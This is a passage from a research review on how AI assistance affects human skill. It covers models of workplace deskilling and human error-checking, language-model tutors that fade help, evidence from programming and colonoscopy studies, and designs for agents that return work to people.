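The results change when workers can choose between two firms that pay the same wages. Workers then prefer the job that builds more skill. This gives firms a reason to engage the more skilled workers, because involving them reduces output less and their added skill is worth more in wages. In the second period, a more capable AI increases engagement, while a more reliable one can increase or reduce it.

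But workers also take their skills with them when they leave. If workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, firms invest no more in skill than they would if workers couldn't leave, and often less. In an example with two firms, one trains its workers fully and the other doesn't train them at all. The second earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it benefits from the skill the first one built.

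These results apply only to workers who are less skilled than the AI. Singh and colleagues assume that everyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill without practice, so their model doesn't cover experts who get rusty. Workers just below the AI's level also lose almost no skill in the model. The manual group in Volz's flight-planning experiment and the pilots who struggled to navigate without a computer give reason to doubt that skill lasts so well without practice.

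According to Singh and colleagues, a 2026 model by Caosun and Aral shows that even a decision-maker who plans ahead can rationally adopt AI in a way that erodes skill in the long run, which they call the "augmentation trap". A protocol by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues, as Gan and Gan summarise it, counts lost expertise as a cost and can recommend keeping jobs that a standard cost-benefit analysis would automate. In Bauer's model, firms also have a commercial reason to keep human skill. Together with legal liability, it can show customers that a firm is competent when they cannot judge its work themselves.

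### Keeping people able to check

Gan and Gan study people who check work alongside an automated checker. They call the ability to detect a particular kind of error without the checker *verification capacity*. Unlike Singh and colleagues' single firm, theirs benefits from human skill even while the automation works, because people and checker contribute separate evidence about each case. The share of errors detected is

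detection = Φ(√(b + K + C) − 1.645)

where b is the evidence an untrained person would have, K is human skill, C is the checker's contribution and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of correct cases.

When b is 0.25, K is 2.46 and C is 6.25, the square root is 2.99 and the organisation detects 91% of errors. If the checker fails, C drops to 0 and detection falls to 50%.

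In the illustration, skill falls by 15% each period, and the organisation can rebuild it through training or by keeping some work manual. The checker is down 20% of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows the results for three checkers after a long spell without failures.

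| Checker | Work kept manual for practice | Human skill (K) | Errors detected with checker | Errors detected when it first fails | After 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. Raising human skill from 0.48 to 2.46 would improve detection by about 0.4 percentage points while the checker works, and by more than 28 points when it fails. Since the checker usually works, the extra skill isn't worth what it would take to build. Over the long run, this organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. But when their checkers fail, it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%.

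In the model, this is the clearest case for letting a skill go. It holds even when managers plan for the long term and their organisation bears all the harm. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, it would detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

Gan and Gan also consider a different goal, in which the organisation has to meet a minimum detection rate whenever the checker fails. Requiring at least 50% does not raise the expected cost with the two weaker checkers, and raises it by about 15% with the strongest. For a failure that could kill people, a minimum seems more sensible than the lowest expected cost, because an average can be good even when performance in a rare emergency is very poor.

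People don't always have to provide that protection. The organisation could use a second checker, delay decisions, suspend the service or bring in outside experts. It could also accept more false alarms. With the strongest checker, allowing 20% false alarms instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill. If one of these options is available in time, the organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve.

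A plan to retrain people after a failure protects the organisation only once the training takes effect. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, skill falls by 10% each period, and training takes four periods to help. It then has to start with a skill level of 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, to still have 1 in the fourth period. It could start with less if trainees were already due to finish, or if people kept their skill by checking manually during the failure.

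These figures come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and its periods do not correspond to any particular length of time. The result that a better checker reduces the value of human skill also depends on the checker being a substitute for that skill. If a better checker made experts more effective instead, an organisation might have reason to keep more skill.

Organisations can estimate the model's main quantities by planting known errors in verified work and testing people with and without the checker, but precise estimates need many cases. A test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases measures the skill in the middle row with a standard error of about 0.8, which is more than twice the loss of about 0.37 that would occur in one period without practice or training. To measure how quickly checkers lose their skill, an organisation would have to test many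 people or leave several periods between tests.

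## Language-model tutors that reduce their help

A chatbot can fully solve 4(x + 2) = 20 for a student who asks, and every equation after it. Designers of older tutoring software could fade help by removing steps from prewritten solutions. A language model writes new help in each reply, so designers who want it to give less over time have to build a way to control how much it gives.

### Refusing to answer and fading

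Many designers have told the model to withhold the answer, partly because of a high-school mathematics trial published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in the trial did better in practice with an AI assistant but worse once they lost it. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) adds that safeguards in the assistant reduced this harm.

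Reducing a harm does not necessarily improve learning. Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared an unrestricted programming assistant, a tutor that was not allowed to write code, and no AI at all. According to Hou and colleagues, both the assistant and the tutor raised students' scores on the task, but neither increased how much they learned.

A tutor that refuses to give answers applies the same rule to a beginner and to a student who has solved fifty equations, so its help doesn't fade. A tutor that only asks questions has little help to withdraw, and it can't help a beginner who is unable to answer them.

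Students also avoid tutors that hold back help. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off the restrictions when they had the option. They cite another in which pupils using a chatbot that only asked questions at first did the minimum, then refused to take part.

The study mode in ChatGPT goes somewhat further than refusing. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mix of Socratic questions (questions that lead the student towards the answer), hints and quizzes. The mode adjusts its lessons to the student's level, based on her answers and its memory of earlier chats. The announcement does not mention reducing help as she improves. Adjusting the level is not the same as fading, because a tutor can set harder questions every month and still give as many hints with each one. Students can also switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation.

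### What a chat tutor needs in order to fade

A tutor needs a record of the learner that lasts from one session to the next. Remembering past chats isn't enough, because the record should show which skills she has used, how much help she had with each, when she last used it, and whether she has done it alone. OpenAI's study mode did not track progress across conversations when it launched in July 2025, although the company was exploring this.

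In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, a position paper without data, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of knowing when to withdraw support the "fading" problem. They want software to distinguish finishing a task from lasting mastery, and they propose removing prompts according to the student's speed and accuracy on past tasks. But if she had help with those tasks, her speed and accuracy partly reflect that help, and the software may withdraw it too early. In their example, an AI provides a structure for the early paragraphs of an essay and none for the last ones. This is a fixed schedule within one essay, unless the software uses her past performance to decide where the structure stops.

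The tutor also needs several levels of help, ordered from least to most. For 4(x + 2) = 20, the first level could be a question about what to do with the bracket. The next could be a hint that the 4 multiplies both terms inside it, then a partial solution that shows 4x + 8 = 20, and finally the full solution.

The rule for moving along the ladder has to work over both minutes and weeks. Within a problem, the tutor can give more help when the student is stuck and less when she makes progress. Between problems, it has to choose how much help to start with. If she has needed only the opening question on her last several equations, it could give her the next one without any help. If she returns after the summer and gets stuck, it should start with more help again. A tutor that adjusts only within problems gives contingent support but doesn't fade it.

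Finally, the tutor has to keep to its rule when a student repeats a request, rewords it or says she gives up. Study mode relied on written instructions to the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour across conversations. A more reliable design stores the current level of help in ordinary software and sends the model only the instructions for that level. The model may still fail to follow them, but it doesn't have to infer from a long conversation how much help to give.

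### Up and down the ladder

Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, a tutor with most of these parts but no long-term record. It puts a chat window beside a sketchpad for plans and an editor for Python code. Learners write short programs, such as one that calculates bus fares.

The researchers listed in advance a few decisions that each program depends on. The bus-fare task, for example, adds a surcharge for travel before 9am, so the learner has to work out what happens at exactly 9:00. The table shows how the tutor's help with this decision increases, using wording adapted from the researchers' instructions to the model.

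| Rung | Help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the decision and points to where the answer is | Is exactly 9:00 peak or off-peak? Look at the wording of the rule. |
| 2 | Narrows the question with a hint | Peak is before 9. Is 9:00 itself before 9? |
| 3 | Solves a similar case and asks the learner to apply it | A shop delivers free above $50, so an order of exactly $50 pays for delivery. What does that mean for 9:00? |
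| Ladder used up | Makes the decision and gives the reason | 9:00 is off-peak, because "before 9am" leaves it out. |

Suppose a learner asks the tutor to write the whole program. The tutor replies that it first needs to know about 9:00, which is rung 1. When she insists, it moves to rung 2 and asks whether 9:00 is before 9. When she says she doesn't know, it gives her the delivery example. She then writes that 9:00 must be off-peak. The software marks that decision as settled and returns to rung 1 for the next one, such as which fare a passenger aged exactly 13 pays.

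If the delivery example had not helped, the tutor would have chosen off-peak itself, explained why and continued with the program. It would still have asked about the other decisions.

The rule is

next rung = 1, if the learner takes up the help

next rung = current rung + 1, if the tutor gave help and she did not take it up

next rung = current rung, in all other cases

The last line covers questions that the tutor can answer directly, such as how a Python command works. Requests for help and requests for finished code count toward the same total, so a learner can't return to the bottom of the ladder by changing how she asks.

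CoMeT limits the model's discretion. Software matches patterns in the learner's text to determine whether she has settled a decision, and test cases show whether her program works. When the tutor presents a similar case, the software keeps the case and the question and discards anything else the model wrote. A separate safety rule gives the learner the current answer if she says she is giving up or has gone through a set number of rounds of help.

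Deciding whether a learner has taken up the help is harder. If the patterns don't show this clearly, the model makes a one-word judgement, and if that is also unclear, a long enough message counts as progress. The paper describes three requests before the tutor gives in, but some of the printed prompts have it give in after two.

The return to rung 1, which Hou and colleagues call "fading", is closer to contingent support. Someone who needed only the first question to settle each of ten decisions gets the same opening help on the eleventh as someone who needed the delivery example every time.

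Frequent prompting may also have a drawback. Hou and colleagues cite a 2015 classroom study by van de Pol and colleagues, in which highly contingent support improved achievement only when teachers gave it infrequently. A tutor that asks about every decision could interrupt work the learner would have managed alone. One decision listed for the bus-fare task is whether to apply a discount before or after the surcharge, but the order matters only if the fare could fall below zero.

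### The comparison with two constant tutors

The researchers compared the ladder tutor with an *answering tutor*, which wrote whatever the learner asked for, and a *question-only tutor*, which gave answers only under the safety rule. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 with different instructions.

Hou and colleagues recruited adult learners through social media. Of the 162 who began, the analysis included the 131 who finished all three tasks. Most were aged 21 to 23, and 72 had no Python experience or less than a year of it. Participants did the tasks in one sitting with no time limit, using a different tutor for each, and the researchers varied the order of the tutors. The table shows the main results.

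| Measure | Answering tutor | Question-only tutor | Ladder tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported effort (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Reported frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put a plan or code in the workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
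| Complete programs written in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Sessions counted as giving away the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

Learners reported significantly more effort with the ladder tutor than with the answering tutor, and about as much as with the question-only tutor. The ladder seems to make a demanding tutor somewhat easier to tolerate, since learners found the ladder tutor less frustrating than the question-only tutor, though by only 0.29 points. When asked which tutor was the most frustrating, 40 people named the ladder tutor and 40 named the question-only tutor.

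The last row of the table makes the ladder tutor look much stricter than it was. The researchers counted every session in which the answering tutor produced a complete program, but for the other two tutors they counted only sessions in which the safety rule took effect. The ladder tutor could also write a complete program after the learner had settled the decisions, or after the tutor had given in on them one at a time, and the researchers counted neither case. It wrote about as many complete programs in the chat as the answering tutor did.

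Where the two tutors put their code may partly explain why the ladder tutor appears to do more work for learners in the workspace figures. The answering tutor produced a complete program in 59.5% of sessions but put something in the workspace in only 23.7%, so in at least a third of sessions its program appeared only in the chat.

The analysis also leaves out the 30 people who did not finish all three tasks. If one tutor made people more likely to quit, these results would not show it, even though quitting is one of the main risks of withholding help.

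Hou and colleagues did not measure unassisted performance, on the day or later, and they say their design is least able to answer questions about retention. Learners were slightly more confident that they could do the task alone after using the ladder tutor (3.33, against 3.13 and 3.15), but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Passing the task is no substitute for measuring unassisted performance, because the three test cases for the bus-fare program use journeys at 8:00 and 12:00, so a program that charges the wrong fare at 9:00 still passes.

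#### When to step back down

Learners often got through all the rungs of the ladder without answering. They took up the help in 37.0% of rounds at rung 1, 27.5% at rung 2 and 21.8% at rung 3. If those rates applied in sequence to each decision, all three rungs would fail about 36% of the time, and the tutor would decide for the learner.

Learners who made progress often did not answer the question directly. Of 515 occasions when the tutor returned to rung 1, only 282 came after an answer. On others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program, said that everything was fine, or asked the tutor to build something.

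Hou and colleagues assessed whether the tutor was wrong to reduce its help by checking how often it later had to make a decision that was still open when it did so. The tutor later made 30.3% of these decisions after learners explained their reasoning, compared with 25.9% after they pasted in work and 20.4% after they just said they were fine. The rate was 65.0% after learners wrote about a different decision, but this is based on only 20 decisions.

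The researchers conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply addresses the right decision, which matters more than how much the reply says. Overall, the tutor later gave in on 28.8% of decisions after relevant replies and 40.3% after irrelevant ones. The evidence for this difference is weak because only 72 decisions had irrelevant replies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 percentage points.

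A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't show whether learners understood. A learner who says she is fine and moves on may never raise the decision again, so the tutor never has to make it for her. That could explain why the replies with the least content had the best result. The researchers also counted a request for the tutor to make the decision as relevant, because the request named the right decision. Relevance may be a sensible test for keeping a conversation on course, but it is a poor reason to reduce a learner's help.

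### From assisted work to unaided work

When researchers measure only work done with help, more explicit help tends to look better. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) asked 20 graduate students in computing to write mathematics problems, such as one about nine friends shaking hands at a party. GPT-4o then gave either two guiding questions or two rewritten versions of the problem, and the students revised their work.

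Each student tried both kinds of help. On a quality scale from 0 to 8, their problems improved by 1.95 points with the rewritten versions and 0.72 points with the questions. Revising took about twice as long with the questions. But students could copy the model's wording into the problem the researchers scored, so copied text may account for part of the larger gain.

The students' first drafts are slightly better evidence of skill, because students wrote them before getting feedback. Each student wrote three problems with each kind of help, so the first drafts of the second and third problems could show whether earlier feedback had helped. First drafts scored almost the same on average, 2.13 with rewritten versions and 2.00 with questions. But these averages include the first problem of each session, and two or three rounds of feedback are unlikely to change how well someone writes problems.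 Sharmin and colleagues did not test students later without help and make no claim about learning.

#### Six weeks of questions, then a free chatbot

Brender and colleagues followed students for longer, in a graduate robotics course in Switzerland. They randomly assigned students to one of two GPT-5 tutors for three programming labs over six weeks. One tutor answered with Socratic questions. The other, a *prompt-refinement* tutor, gave no help until the student had written a clear request that showed some thinking. It also suggested better versions of the request, and in the third lab students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggestions unchanged.

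The analysis covers the 66 students who attended the third lab. In the first lab, the Socratic group did significantly worse on the programming tasks. By the third, the two groups did equally well on them, and the Socratic group improved significantly more from the lab's pre-test to its post-test.

That improvement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Socratic group started the third lab 0.52 standard deviations behind and gained 0.72 more than the other group, so it finished only about 0.2 ahead. With 66 students, a gap that small could easily arise by chance. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the Socratic group's gain. The first two labs showed no difference in learning.

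The students then had three weeks to work on a project with a version of the chatbot that answered freely. Neither tutor had faded its restrictions beforehand, so this tested an abrupt change to unrestricted help. Among the 52 students who used the chatbot, 13 of the 29 from the Socratic group mainly asked it for explanations, compared with 4 of the 23 from the prompt-refinement group.

Six weeks with the Socratic tutor may therefore have changed how students used an unrestricted chatbot, which matters because most students will have access to one. But students chose whether to use the chatbot for the project, and those who did may not represent their original groups. Project teams with more students who asked for explanations did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who mainly asked for debugging help. This doesn't show that the Socratic tutor improved understanding, because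 the researchers examined students in teams of four, and stronger students may ask for more explanations.

#### Writing alone two or three weeks later

A study of English lessons in a South Korean middle school did include unaided work. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 157 eighth-graders a writing assistant called WriteAid for two assignments in 2024, and analysed data from the 133 who consented. The researchers told the model to guide pupils step by step, and to choose for each reply among six kinds of support, such as hints, explanations and questions. The six kinds came from the same 2010 review that named fading as a key characteristic of scaffolding, but the design had no rule for reducing support over time.

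Two or three weeks after the lessons, pupils wrote about the same topic without the teacher or the AI. High-scoring pupils correctly reused 65.8% of the sentences they had built with WriteAid in the autumn assignment, middle-scoring pupils 37.8% and low-scoring pupils 14.0%. In class, 86.2% of the low scorers' sentences had been grammatically correct, so it was hard to tell from their work with the assistant what they would later write alone.

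The gap between the groups comes partly from the method. Myung and colleagues grouped pupils by their scores on that same unaided essay, and a pupil who remembered correct sentences would score higher on it. No pupils did the assignment without WriteAid or with a different version of it, so the study can't show whether the assistant helped or harmed anyone's writing. The study also tested memory for particular sentences more than the ability to write new ones.

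The chat records show how constant guidance can fail a struggling pupil. The researchers closely read the messages of 15 pupils. High scorers expressed confusion or annoyance about 4 times per writing session. Middle and low scorers did so about 12 times, mostly in the second half of the session, when time was running out. Low scorers often answered "I don't know" repeatedly while the assistant kept offering steps.

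With a ladder, repeated "I don't know" replies would lead to more help, and eventually the answer. The researchers similarly conclude that withholding answers may not suit less proficient pupils in a short lesson. They also say that the guidance increased those pupils' reliance on the system. The records can't show this without a comparison group, because pupils who find English hard would probably ask any assistant for more help.

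WriteAid also made it harder for the teacher to spot common problems. The teacher used to stop the class for a short lesson when several pupils asked about the same thing, but many of those questions now went to the AI. A tutor that keeps a record to decide when to reduce its help could show that record to the teacher, who might also catch cases where the software has withdrawn help too early. Woollaston and colleagues suggest going further by letting teachers change an AI tutor's goals and limits during a lesson.

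#### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares fading help with constant help on a later test without AI. Hou and colleagues varied how the tutor responded but did not test students without it. The South Korean pupils wrote unaided, but all had the same assistant. Brender and colleagues compared two tutors that never reduced their help.

Researchers could run the comparison with a ladder like CoMeT's. In one group, the starting rung would fall as each student's record improved, and in a second it would stay the same all term. Each student in a third group would get the same sequence of starting rungs as a partner in the first, regardless of their own progress, much as Bailey and colleagues did with automation. Everyone would take a test without AI a month after the last session. Comparing the first group with the second would show whether fading helps, and comparing it with the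 third would show whether fading has to follow the student's own competence. The researchers would need about 175 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups.

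## Workplace assistants and agents that leave work to people

An assistant that holds back help at work needs a stronger justification than a tutor does, because workers use an assistant to get something done, while students, at least in principle, use a tutor to learn. Two studies provide most of that justification. In one, programmers learned less about a new tool when they had AI help. In the other, experienced doctors did worse without AI after their clinics introduced it than they had before.

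### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A random half had an AI assistant, GPT-4o in a chat window, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Both groups could search the web. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find faults in Trio code, read it, and understand Trio's concepts.

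People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.74). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the loss could be slight or large. The researchers report the difference as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them in the group without the assistant.

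The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without the assistant made a median of three errors as they worked, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio's own concepts. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to the assistant.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant by how they used it.

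| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
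| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in the library. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows programme supported the research, acknowledges that the patterns don't show what caused the difference in scores.

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it doesn't show what participants remembered later. They were paid a flat fee and told to finish quickly, which gave them little reason to study Trio. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported that Tom Smykowski, a blogger on Medium, argued that the experiment measured how people learn something new, not what AI does to programmers in general. He is right, but the problem isn't limited to inexperienced programmers. More than half of the participants had written code for at least seven years, and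 average scores were lower with the assistant at every level of experience.

### Endoscopists after exposure to AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied endoscopists who were already skilled at using a camera to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after.

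The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

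Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer trends as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference.

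Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a box appear around a growth may search less thoroughly without the software. That would be a lapse of attention, which might pass within days.

A Norwegian trial suggests that any effect may be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

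| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but had not clearly learned to find more without it.

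Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI also hadn't improved that group's detection, so they may never have relied on it.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for medical training, uses *never-skilling* to mean failing to acquire a skill and *deskilling* to mean losing one. The evidence for never-skilling is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. The evidence for deskilling comes from one before-and-after study, and the most similar trial did not find the same effect.

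### What changes from the cockpit

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) applies four lessons from aviation to AI assistants: people monitor machines poorly, struggle to take over when something goes wrong, lose skills they don't use, and trust the machine too readily. All four seem likely to apply to office work. The remedies are harder to transfer, because adaptive automation hands over tasks that, unlike much office work, run continuously and show their results at once.

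A pilot has to stay in the cockpit whether or not the autopilot is on, so ten minutes of manual control take little time from anything else. A developer can do other work while an agent builds a new feature, so every hour of work the agent hands back to her delays something she or her employer wanted.

An agent may also work for hours, reading files and changing code, before it reports back. If it hands over a half-finished job, the developer first has to understand code she didn't write. Many agents ask for permission along the way, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely. Approving requests takes up a person's time but doesn't give her practice at the work.

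Mistakes also take longer to notice. Montgomery's students could see within moments that their water levels were wrong. If an agent misunderstands how a shop calculates refunds, nobody may notice for months, and by then the agent may have built other features on the mistake. A trigger based on poor results would therefore return the work to people too late.

Finally, few jobs have an agreed measure of unassisted skill. Endoscopists have the adenoma detection rate, and pilots have simulator checks. Shen and Tamkin had to write their own quiz for a single software library, and went through five versions. The figures employers already collect, such as the number of tasks finished, measure the person and the AI together.

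### Four designs

The table compares four ways for an assistant or agent to leave work to people. No published study described here tested any of them by measuring what workers could do alone after months with an agent.

| Design | Trigger | Main cost | What it could preserve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return whole tasks on a schedule | Time since the person last did such a task alone | Slower output | The whole skill, including planning and recovering from mistakes | One inconclusive experiment with flight-planning students |
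| Leave chosen steps to the person | The agent reaches a step on a list | Interruptions and waiting | Only those steps | Tested in tutoring software |
| Ask for the person's judgement first | An important decision, or a random sample of decisions | A few minutes each time | Diagnosis and judgement, but not carrying out the work | Tested for overreliance on AI, but not for later skill |
| Reduce help by measured competence | A score on work done without AI | Testing time and monitoring of staff | Whatever the test measures | Tested in tutoring software |

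#### Whole tasks on a schedule

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do their underlying work without AI, or rotate between doing it with and without AI. The tool would only need to record when each person last did each kind of task alone. A developer who tracked down a fault without AI yesterday would not have to do so again today.

In the closest experiment, flight-planning students who alternated between manual and automated work found the final manual trial less taxing than those who had used the tablet throughout, but were not clearly more accurate.

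The Polish study is less encouraging. The centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors were already alternating between working with it and without it. Of the 1,382 colonoscopies the researchers counted after the software arrived, doctors performed 47% without it. If the software caused the drop in detection, doing nearly half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it.

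One reason might be a lack of feedback, since a doctor working alone doesn't find out which adenomas she missed. An AI could provide feedback on a returned task by reviewing the person's work afterwards. Sellen and Horvitz similarly suggest considering when AI should monitor people, as a spellchecker does, instead of people monitoring AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The trial was a training exercise, not a job, but it shows that people can gain skill with AI when they do the task themselves.

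#### Chosen steps

An agent can do most of a job and leave certain parts for the person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Learning mode that leaves some of the code for the user to write. Its Explanatory mode adds explanations but leaves no work for the user. Anthropic says such modes are designed to foster understanding. Shen and Tamkin also mention these modes but tested only an ordinary assistant.

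Their results help in choosing which steps to leave to people. Participants who pasted in the assistant's code had quiz scores similar to those of participants who typed it out by hand. A tool that leaves the typing to people would therefore slow them down and probably teach them nothing.

The errors that participants made without the assistant are a better guide to which work to leave to people. In the Trio library, a programmer who starts a background job without telling the program to wait for it gets a warning. To fix this, she has to understand how Trio runs jobs, which is the library's central idea. A tool could leave her the function where that mistake is likely and write the rest.

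Because the user turns Learning mode on or off, it is closer to adaptable automation than to fading. A version that faded would record which ideas the user had used correctly and, over time, leave her larger pieces of the code to write. It would also have to work out whether she wrote the code herself or got it from another chatbot.

#### Judgement first

The agent can also finish its work but hide its conclusion until the person has recorded her own. When a program crashes, for example, the developer writes down the cause she suspects before seeing the agent's diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues call this a *pre-commitment mechanism*. It guards against *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

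Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that requirements of this kind can reduce overreliance on AI. They studied decisions people made while the AI was available, so the result doesn't show that people's own judgement lasts. Still, people who have to commit to an answer get some practice at reaching one.

This design is inexpensive and produces a useful record of what the person would have decided alone on real cases. But someone who handles 30 decisions a day will soon type anything just to dismiss the box. Asking about one decision in ten, chosen at random, would keep the record representative and might encourage the person to keep giving honest answers.

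It preserves less skill than handing back a whole task does, because a developer can name the likely cause of many crashes without ever having to fix one.

#### Measured competence

Tsim and colleagues propose a framework called SCAN, which sorts a medical trainee's tasks into four groups:

- *Substitute*: The AI does a task that the trainee doesn't yet know how to do or check.
- *Complement*: The trainee knows the task well and uses AI to go further than either could alone.
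- *Aid*: The trainee does the reasoning, with AI as temporary support.
- *Non-negotiable*: The trainee learns from a human expert and leaves the AI out.

As trainees learn, tasks should move toward greater independence. SCAN is an untested proposal, and it depends on trainees judging their own ability. Tsim and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 study in which 95% to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had examined virtual patients. Scores on unaided work would be a safer basis for deciding when to move a task. For tasks in the Substitute group, someone else also needs to check the AI's work, since the trainee can't.

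A trainee who scores badly may need more help for now, while an expert whose scores have dropped probably needs more work without help. A tool therefore needs a record of past scores as well as the latest one, because following the same rule for both people will fail one of them.

Like Gan and Gan, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, here in an agent's output. People who miss them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The researchers warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. People might also learn to spot the kinds of errors testers tend to plant and overlook others.

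### A developer's week

Suppose a developer maintains the payment software for an online shop, with an agent that writes most of the code. Her team has decided to preserve three skills: finding the cause of a fault, predicting what a change might break, and reviewing code. The team is content to leave routine work, such as converting files between formats, to the agent permanently. The table shows how the four designs might fit into one week.

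| Day | Work | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Add discount codes to the shop | The agent, after she writes down what the change could break | She commits to a judgement before she sees the agent's plan |
| Tuesday | Find out why some refunds are a cent too low | The developer alone | She last found a fault alone five weeks ago, and the team's limit is four |
| Wednesday | Fix a failure that stops customers from paying | Both, with all the help the agent can give | An emergency is the wrong time to practise |
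| Thursday | Move the payment code to a new library | The agent, except for one function | The library is new to her, and the function depends on its central idea |
| Friday | Review ten of the agent's changes | The developer, without the agent's summary | A colleague has planted faults in two of them |

Tuesday's fault is a good one to hand back because it is real but not urgent, and the team can easily test whether she has fixed it. The agent works on the same fault in the background, much as in the parallel calculation that De Greef and Arciszewski proposed for naval officers. When she finishes, she compares the two solutions. If she corrected the rounding in one place and the agent found three places that needed correcting, she learns which ones she missed.

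Suppose the returned work adds 15 minutes on Monday, two and a half hours on Tuesday, 45 minutes on Thursday and half an hour on Friday. That comes to four hours, or a tenth of a 40-hour week. The four-week limit is also invented, since none of the research on practice intervals covers this kind of work.

On Friday, her colleague plants the faults in copies of the code, so they can't reach a customer. The team counts how many she catches and how many good changes she rejects, because anyone can catch every fault by rejecting every change.

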